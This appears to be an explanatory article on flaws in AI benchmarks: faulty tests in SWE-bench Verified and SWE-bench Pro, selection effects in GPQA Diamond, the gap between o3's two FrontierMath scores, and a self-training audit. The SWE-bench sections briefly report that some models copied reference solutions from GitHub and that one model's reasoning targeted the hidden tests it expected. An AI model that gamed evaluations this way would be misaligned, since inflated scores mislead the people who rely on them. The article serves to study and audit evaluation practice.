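Each SWE-bench task comes from the history of one of 12 open-source Python projects. Somebody reported a problem, called an issue, and a developer later changed the code to fix it and added tests. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check that the problem is gone. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the model has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test in both groups.

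These tests determine whether a model's fix counts as correct, but the developers wrote them to check their own fix, not every possible fix. In one task from the library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the fix. The issue doesn't mention the warning, so a model could repair the function sensibly and still fail.

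### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more, or reported another serious fault. The reviewers objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the problems and to the tests in 61.1%. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems.

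The human review left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that should take a developer more than an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500. Still, only 45 of the 500 should take more than an hour, and 196 should take less than 15 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. Some of the difference comes from the larger share of easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI argues that removing impossible tasks also mattered, because scores rose among tasks with similar time estimates. This is reasonable evidence, but each time category is broad, and the removed tasks may also have been the harder ones within it.

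### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description:

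| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5 | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description never mentions | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1 | 7 |

One task with a narrow test involves Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The task is to make it read type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds in Python code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A solution that reads the hints correctly but uses a different function name fails before the tests start.

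In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the developer had fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. If the leading model had failed all 82, only about 14 of its roughly 95 failures would have been on tasks without a known fault.

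But 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling, because some faulty tasks can still be solved. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. If a model that scored 80.9% had solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have failed about 45 of the remaining tasks, not 14. The best model may therefore have had more room for real improvement than the 2.7-point gap suggests.

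The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Some of them probably have faults too, but o3 solved them consistently, so those faults do little to lower scores.

### Why faults collect among the hardest questions

A task can be hard because it demands skill or because its answer key rejects good answers. As models improve, they stop failing sound tasks but go on failing faulty ones. Suppose that 50 of 500 tasks are faulty, and that every model fails 90% of those. The share of faulty tasks among a model's failures then depends on how well it does on the 450 sound ones:

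| Share of sound tasks the model fails (%) | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks failed | Faulty share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 45 | 17 |
| 20 | 90 | 45 | 33 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 45 | 67 |

Every row uses the same benchmark. If a researcher builds a hard subset from the questions the strongest model gets wrong, two thirds of the subset's answer keys are wrong, compared with a tenth in the full benchmark.

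Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the description and tests of each SWE-bench Verified task and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable fix. A task counted as faulty only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. These were clear cases, so it probably makes more mistakes on borderline tasks.

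The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. On average, the 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so nearly two thirds of all their failures were on flagged tasks.

These numbers don't prove that the tests are at fault, since the two models may have flagged difficult tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen unflagged tests, 29% of the failed solutions passed, and many of the ones they inspected were incomplete. Looser tests let some bad solutions through, but the 32-point difference suggests that many of the solutions to flagged tasks were good.

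If all the newly passing solutions were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. Even half of such a gain would exceed most differences that papers report between methods.

Repeated runs don't reveal faulty tests, because a faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time. The standard deviation across seeds can therefore be tiny even when the score is several points too low.

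### Why memorised fixes look like skill

Most models were trained on public code that includes the projects behind SWE-bench. A skilled model can pass a sound task without having seen the original fix, but if the task has a hidden requirement, a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage that skill can't fully make up for.

OpenAI gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for one task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

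To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over as many as 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a task's description and the exact change to the code when given only the task's identification number. The models had therefore memorised some tasks, but OpenAI published examples and not the number of tasks each model remembered, so nobody can calculate from them how many points of a score come from memory. A model may also pass a faulty task by guessing the developer's choice or inferring it from similar code in the project.

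Memorized fixes can reverse the ranking of two models. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, 56 had no serious fault. Suppose one model solves all 56 and none of the 82 faulty tasks, while a less skilled model solves 28 of the sound tasks and has memorized the fixes for 41 of the faulty ones. The more skilled model scores 41% on this hard subset, and the other scores 50%. If both solve the remaining 362 tasks, the less skilled model also leads on the full benchmark, 86.2% to 83.6%.

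OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, which Scale AI had built from longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also use the benchmark, for its public dashboard of AI capabilities.

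The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation, about five months after making it.

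The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which can all make good solutions fail. They also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass, so a ceiling can't be calculated as it was for SWE-bench Verified. If the 27.4% of tasks that OpenAI calls broken were impossible, no model could score above 72.6%, yet the best score was 80.3%. At least 7.7 points must therefore have come from those tasks. The agents considered weak tests the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks, so some of those points probably came from lucky guesses, memory or cheating.

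Models could cheat on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. When GitHub was blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks account for 15.6 points, more than run noise could plausibly produce on a test of this size.

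In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent reviewer checked 100 random tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault. OpenAI's result was different, perhaps partly because of how it chose tasks. OpenAI filtered tasks using records of failed attempts, which are good at exposing tests that reject correct solutions. Lenient tests are harder to find this way because they cause few failures. For the same reason, the faulty tests in a hard subset chosen by model failures will mostly be too strict, while lenient ones will remain among the apparently easy tasks and inflate scores there.

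Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version in October 2026. They had agents and human engineers look for faults, then discarded 89 tasks, which left 642, and repaired 391 of those. When they changed an instruction in response to a reported fault, an engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone. Of 27 instruction repairs they examined, 18 were to tasks that every tested system had failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. Adding a missing requirement makes a task easier as well as fairer, but the size of the change suggests that the earlier failures had little to do with programming ability.

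The best system now solves 99.4% of the tasks, so Dan and colleagues also selected a "Hard" subset. They started with the 54 tasks that at least two of five model families failed, and experts removed three. Engineers later had to edit the instructions of 39 of the remaining 51 tasks (76%), compared with at most 22% elsewhere in the revised benchmark. The engineers may have read the hard tasks more closely, but a difference this large again suggests that faults are concentrated in the tasks that models fail. Selecting tasks by model failure also biases comparisons on the subset.

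The audits' counts of faulty tasks among the 731 differ widely, mainly because the audits checked for different things. The lowest count comes from *One to More, More to One* (2026), a training study that required a clean set of tasks. It excludes only tasks for which a public audit had released specific evidence of a fault, and keeps 618.

| Audit or exclusion rule | What counts | Tasks | Share of 731 (%) |
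|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Faults with published evidence for the task | 113 | 15.5 |
| OpenAI, agents | Any serious fault in the task | 200 | 27.4 |
| OpenAI, engineers | Any serious fault in the task | 249 | 34.1 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details | 258 | 35.3 |
| Dan and colleagues | Anything repaired or discarded, including grading software | 480 | 65.7 |

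Of the 480 tasks in the last row, 247 mainly needed repairs to the grading software or the environment in which the code runs, so the 66% is not an estimate of how many tasks have unfair descriptions or tests. *TestJack* (2026) also finds problems in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, where the descriptions of 29 of the 113 tasks leave out a requirement.

### Scores on 477, 484 and 500 tasks

Even before these audits, developers often left tasks out for technical reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but on only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23 because their reference solutions did not reliably pass on its computers.

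A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 solved tasks. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full set would be 74.9% × 477/500, or 71.5%. If it had solved them all, the score would be 76.1%. More generally, for a score s on n of N tasks:

lowest possible full score = s × n/N

highest possible full score = s × n/N + (N − n)/N

If 23 of 500 tasks are left out, counting them all as solved gives a score 4.6 points higher than counting them all as failed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, it reported that the model's 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the omitted tasks were counted as failures.

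| Model | Reported score on 477 tasks (%) | Omitted tasks all failed (%) | Omitted tasks all solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 76.1 |

The lower figure rests on a deliberately harsh assumption and is not a better estimate. OpenAI dropped the tasks because of its own infrastructure, not because GPT-5 had failed them, so the omission doesn't create the selection bias that comes from discarding a model's failures. It also doesn't affect GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3, because OpenAI left out the same tasks for both. It does matter when a reader compares GPT-5 with a model that another company tested on all 500 tasks. A rival that scored 73% on the full set would be behind GPT-5's published score but ahead of its lowest possible score.

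It also affects the slowdown that led to OpenAI's audit. The company's starting point of 74.9% matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. If the later 80.9% covers all 500, the real rise could be between 4.8 and 9.4 points, and is most likely near 6.

In practice, the effect is often small. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's systems, for instance when a test needs internet access. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points. When Epoch removed them from another group's published results for GPT-5 Mini, the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run by that group had solved 11 of the 16, so they are not all impossible. The effect may be larger for other models, but this result makes the harsh assumption look unrealistic.

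Removing faulty tasks can change a score much more. Suppose a model solves 80.9% of the 500 tasks, and a researcher removes the 82 that OpenAI found to be faulty. The model's score would rise to 96.8% if it had failed all 82, but only to 89.4% if it had solved 31 of them. Two models with the same score on the full benchmark can therefore differ by seven points on the cleaned one, with the lower score going to the model that solved more of the faulty tasks.

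For this reason, publishing both scores is more informative than replacing one with the other. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish both whenever a cleaner subset exists, along with its audit results, its checks for leaked solutions and the hidden requirements in its tests. Readers also need the list of tasks, because a score labelled "SWE-bench Pro" may now cover 731, 642 or 618 tasks. OpenAI named the 23 tasks it left out when evaluating GPT-5, so others can repeat the comparison on the same set.

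### How experts chose the GPQA Diamond questions

GPQA consists of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer each one, as did three skilled non-experts, who could search the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, chosen because most of the non-experts answered them wrongly and either both experts answered correctly or one did and the other made a clear mistake.

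The condition on non-experts makes the set harder, but by itself it would also select questions with wrong answer keys, since non-experts get those wrong too. The condition on experts limits this, because a question with a wrong key passes only if an expert independently reaches the same wrong answer as the question's author. SWE-bench's reviewers read the tests and judged whether they seemed fair, which is a weaker check than solving the problem without seeing the answer.

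The drawback is that the validators' answers decided which questions stayed. According to LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, the validators' accuracy was 65% on the full set, or 74% excluding mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards, and 81.3% on the Diamond subset. The Diamond figure is a poor measure of how well experts do on these questions. A question that both validators got wrong could not enter the subset, so their accuracy on the subset could not have been below 50%, whatever their ability.

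Suppose each validator has the same probability p of answering any question correctly, and the set keeps every question that at least one of the two answers correctly. The expected accuracy on the questions kept is:

p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

Two people guessing among four options (p = 25%) would score 57% on a set chosen this way, and two people with p = 65% would score 74%. The actual rule was stricter, because a question with one wrong answer stayed only if the mistake was clear. If that removed half of those questions, the validators' accuracy would rise to 82.5%, slightly above their actual 81.3%. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole difference between 65% and 81.3%, and new experts with the same ability would still score 65%.

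The selection here makes the old score too high, whereas building a set from a model's failures makes it too low. Real questions do differ, however, and removing those with faulty answer keys should make the remaining ones genuinely easier for an expert. The best way to find out how much easier is to give them to experts who had no part in the selection.

### Two scores for human experts

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, for comparison with its new model o1 (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). A press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts their score at just under 70%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of evaluation code, gives a more exact figure of 69.7% and credits it to "the paper". That attribution is almost certainly wrong, because the original GPQA validators scored 65% on the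 full set and 81.3% on Diamond. The 69.7% figure is consistent with the score reported for OpenAI's experts and corresponds to 138 correct answers on Diamond's 198 questions.

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Did their answers help choose the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validators | Full set | 65 | No |
| Original validators, ignoring clear mistakes | Full set | 74 | No |
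| Original validators | Diamond | 81.3 | Yes |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7 | No |

Whether o1 beat the experts depends on which of the last two rows it is compared with. It scored 77.3%, 7.6 points above the recruited experts but 4.0 points below the original validators. OpenAI compared it with the recruited experts and announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. That comparison is fairer, because neither o1's answers nor the recruited experts' answers were used to select the questions, whereas the original validators' answers were.

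The 69.7% figure also has weaknesses. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how much time they had or whether they earned more for correct answers. Less motivated experts would score lower on the same questions, so selection may not explain the entire 11.6-point gap. The true expert score could plausibly be in the 70s.

People also mix up these expert baselines. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the expert accuracy on GPQA Diamond, but that figure is for the full set. A later OpenAI announcement compares GPT-4's 39% score from GPQA's release in 2023 with an expert baseline of 70%, although OpenAI's own experts didn't answer the Diamond questions until 2024. A model that scores 75% is ten points above the 65% baseline but six points below the 81% baseline.

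Small differences between models are uncertain too. Epoch AI tested one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied within this range even when the set-up stayed the same. Prompts may still have an effect, since a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed in such a test. But a paper needs more than a rise from 74% to 80% to show that a new method works.

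By September 2026, the leading models had scored above every human baseline. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%, a difference of half a question. The company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions (roughly 16 of the 198) may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the invalid ones by chance would score about 94%. Gains beyond that may come mostly from luck, leaked answers or skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

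## FrontierMath: two scores for o3 on different sets of problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them secret so that models can't train on them. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A model answers by submitting a short Python program, and a computer compares the program's output with the known answer.

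In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *o3 oh my* put the previous record at 2%. Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The version of o3 that OpenAI had publicly released by then scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

### What each score covered

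According to the thread, OpenAI's test set was "FrontierMath 2024-11-26". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that this set has 180 problems and that Epoch used a later set of 290. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About 25% | About 10% |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Model | o3 before its release | Released o3 |
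| Computation | Not stated | Probably up to 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Attempts | Not stated | One submitted answer per problem |

The figure of 100,000 tokens is an inference. Epoch's limit later stood at one million, after a tenfold increase in November 2025.

OpenAI's chart had two bars for o3, a dark one at about 7% and a light one at 25%. The LessWrong post *o3* notes that OpenAI didn't explain the light bar. The post assumes that the dark bar shows one attempt per problem and guesses that the light one shows a majority vote, in which the model answers each problem many times, perhaps 128, and submits its most common answer. An update to the post rules out the possibility that o3 got credit if any of several submitted answers was right.

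A majority vote can greatly raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. A single attempt scores 0.3 points on average, but the most common of 128 answers will almost always be correct. Voting lowers the score on problems where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

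### Noise can't explain the gap

The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290 problems. If the two sets were independent samples, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points, so the difference would be about four times its standard error. The sets probably share many problems, which would normally make the true standard error smaller because both scores would depend on the same easy and hard problems.

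Something other than luck therefore caused most of the gap. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code, check its work and try again), allowed more computation, or tested the model on a different mix of problems. The model had also changed.

### How the mix of problems changes a total

Epoch sorts its problems into tiers by difficulty. According to *o3*, in December 2024 about 25% were in Tier 1 (undergraduate or olympiad level), 50% in Tier 2 (graduate level), and 25% in Tier 3 (early research level). Epoch later added a harder Tier 4.

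In this invented example, one model takes two sets of 100 problems and has the same accuracy within each tier both times:

| Tier | Accuracy (%) | Problems in set A | Solved in set A | Problems in set B | Solved in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| All | – | 100 | 24 | 100 | 12 |

The total halves although the model is no worse at any kind of problem. The change in the total equals the change in each tier's share multiplied by the model's accuracy on that tier, added up across the tiers. Here Tier 1's share falls by 30 points and the model's accuracy there is 40%, so the total falls by 12 points. Tier 3's share rises by the same 30 points but adds nothing, because the model's accuracy there is zero. Readers can undo such a shift by reweighting the tier scores, as Mehrbakhsh and colleagues did with image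 sets, but only if the developer publishes a score for each tier.

A shift of this kind cannot fully explain o3's two scores if Epoch's 290 problems include all 180 of OpenAI's. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 of the other problems, it would still have scored 15.5% on the larger set. Epoch measured about 10%, or 29 correct answers. Under this assumption, the change of problems accounts for at most 9.5 of the 15 points between the two scores. If o3 solved the added problems half as often as the original ones, the change would account for less than five points.

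Epoch's ten published problems weaken this bound slightly because they are not among the 290. If all ten were in OpenAI's set and o3 had solved every one, the lowest possible score would be 12.1%. The bound would also be weaker if Epoch had replaced or rewritten many of the early problems before February 2025.

### Computation, scaffold and model version

OpenAI's two bars are the best public evidence on how computation affected o3's score. If they show the same model on the same problems, the way OpenAI ran o3 changed its score by 18 points, more than the gap between OpenAI's higher score and Epoch's. Epoch's 10% is also only three points from the dark bar, little more than one standard error, so Epoch may have reproduced OpenAI's lower score. But this depends on what the bars mean, which OpenAI did not state.

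It also changes the size of the gain. The thread compared 25% with a previous record of 2%, an improvement of 23 points. According to *o3*, the dark bar is most comparable to the old record, and on that basis the improvement was about five points. That would still be a large relative gain, but it would mean that much of the headline figure came from the extra computation OpenAI gave o3.

Set-up can make an even larger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, where models explore unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organiser's standard software and 99.9% with different software (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the higher score to a set-up that changes two settings to better match real use.

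The change of model is harder to assess. According to Gülen, OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. A model tuned this way may write shorter reasoning and solve fewer hard problems, in which case the explanations based on the new version and on less computation partly overlap. To separate them, researchers outside OpenAI would need access to the December version so they could run both versions on the same problems with the same limits.

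Extra computation or repeated attempts are the most likely main cause of the 15-point difference, and the different problems probably contributed less. The public evidence isn't enough to estimate how many points each accounts for. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's 25% was false, because the score may be accurate for a set-up that customers could not use.

### Who could see the problems

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and owns them. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which OpenAI would get only the problem statements. Epoch was still finalising this held-out set, so it could not have used the set to check the 25% score when OpenAI announced it.

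A held-out set can reveal whether a company has trained on the material it owns, because a model trained on that material should do better on problems whose solutions it could have seen than on equally hard problems whose solutions it couldn't. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One reader replied that Epoch should get this in writing.

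OpenAI's access to solutions is a poor explanation for the gap between o3's scores, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the 290 problems on which the released model scored 10%. Memorised answers could explain the gap only if the December version had learned them and the released version had not.

Epoch later published separate results for the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model:

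| Tier | Accuracy where OpenAI had the solutions (%) | Accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 52 (of 237) | 42 (of 53) |
| 4 | 25 (of 28) | 55 (of 20) |

OpenAI had the statements of the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but not the solutions, and it had neither for Tier 4. The ten-point difference in the first row has a standard error of 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 30-point difference in the second row is in the opposite direction, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI concludes that neither difference is significant.

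These results give no sign that OpenAI's access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, but the test is not very sensitive. With 53 held-out problems, an advantage has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the test could miss a five-point gain from a company's access. An earlier result is in the same direction as the Tier 4 row. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and that five of them were among the 20 held out.

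The score also depends on the number of attempts. Those two runs each solved six of the 48 problems (13%), but not the same six, so counting a problem as solved if either run got it right raises the score to 17%. The effect is much larger with far more attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once.

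### Disclosure and version numbers

Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch AI says it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so more systematically. It has promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and its benchmark pages now mention OpenAI's funding and access.

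Epoch also labels its problem sets by date, gives the benchmark version numbers and keeps a public list of changes. The entries in Epoch AI's list show why a model's score can change after its release:

- When Epoch raised the token limit in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.
- In January 2026, Epoch corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on that tier. This gave stronger models a second chance that weaker ones didn't get, though one problem out of 48 is worth only 2.1 points.
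- Epoch marked problems as wrong if technical errors kept a model from finishing them after at least ten retries. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, with 21 of the 290 problems marked wrong for this reason. Its score could have been as high as 17% if it would have solved them all.

OpenAI handled technical failures differently on SWE-bench Verified, leaving the affected tasks out of the total. Either method works if the evaluator publishes the number of affected tasks, as both evaluators did.

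Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The largest change to the benchmark followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models' rankings stayed similar but all their scores rose, so a higher score on version 2 than on version 1 does not necessarily mean that a model improved. Both of o3's scores predate the correction, and if the faulty problems were unevenly spread between the two sets, they could have widened or narrowed the gap.

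### Scores in 2026

Version 2 has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Epoch computes scores on the private ones, which leaves 285 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4. When the version came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI later published these Tier 4 scores:

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 (%) | Problems solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
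| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 30 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The best Tier 4 score has since reached 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares that model with others. GPT-5, an older model, scored 22%.

Progress on this scale is far too large to be noise, but the order of the leading models is less certain. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5 solved, the lead could still be chance, because when two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them solves all four one time in eight. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which favours models with more levels to choose from.

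Epoch has since built a benchmark that avoids some of these difficulties. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. No solutions were known, so a sponsor could not have seen them in advance.

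## Self-improvement checked against a model that was never trained

Epoch AI counted the Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of two runs. The total was higher than for either run alone, although the model had not changed. Researchers use the same kind of count to judge whether training has taught a model anything new. They give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training, then count the problems it solved only before and those it solved only after. Average accuracy can't show whether the model learned anything new, because it also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve.

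Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, turned this into a score called the expansion rate. For each of several small open models, they collected problems that the model had failed 1,024 times. They then gave a trained version of the model 1,024 attempts at each problem. The expansion rate is the share of these problems that the trained version solved at least once. DeepScaleR, whose eight-point gain on AIME 2024 held up in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, solved only 6 of its 115 problems (5%). The best of four models trained by reinforcement learning solved 21 of 99 (21%). Two models trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, reached 59% and 66%.

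The definition assumes that the untrained model would score zero again on a second try. For a problem with solve rate p and k attempts each time, the chance that an unchanged model fails every time and then succeeds at least once is:

chance of a false gain = (1 − p)ᵏ × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

With 1,024 attempts per run, a problem that the model solves once in 2,000 tries has a 24% chance of going unsolved in the first run and being solved in the second, which would count as a false gain. This is regression to the mean again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tell users to run the untrained model first, which would measure the effect, but they expect a result of nearly zero. Their table of expansion rates has no entry for an untrained model tested twice.

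### An audit with a frozen control

An August 2026 audit of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, included a frozen control. The control was an untrained copy of the model that went through the same evaluation as the trained ones, so any change in which problems it solved was measurement error.

The audit team used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. Training had three rounds. In each round, the team collected answers to 256 mathematics problems and trained the model on a selection of them. They compared four ways of doing this:

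- Majority-vote self-training samples eight answers per problem and keeps one that agrees with the most common result, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.
- STaR, an older self-training method, samples four answers and keeps one that matches the known correct answer.
- Distillation keeps correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. It is not self-training, and the team included it to check that their tests could detect new abilities.
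- Majority-vote reinforcement learning rewards answers that agree with the majority and penalises the others.

Before training and after each round, the team sampled 128 answers to every test question, plus one answer at temperature zero. They used three question sets:

| Question set | Problems | Starting point of the untrained model | Changes the set can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a fixed sample balanced by subject and level | 200 | Solves about 169 at least half the time | Mostly losses |
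| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 60 | Solves 8 at least half the time and 22 rarely or never | Mostly gains |
| Difficulty band | 1,163 | Solves 711 at least half the time | Both, but no first-ever solutions |

The team had predicted that majority-vote training would do the most damage where the votes were least reliable. When they trained the model on the AIME problems themselves, only 26% to 30% of the votes were correct, yet the model lost no AIME problems. But it had only eight to lose, so losing even one would have meant a loss rate of 12.5%. Hard subsets are poorly suited to detecting harm from training because the model has so few correct answers to lose.

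### Why the difficulty band needed a second measurement

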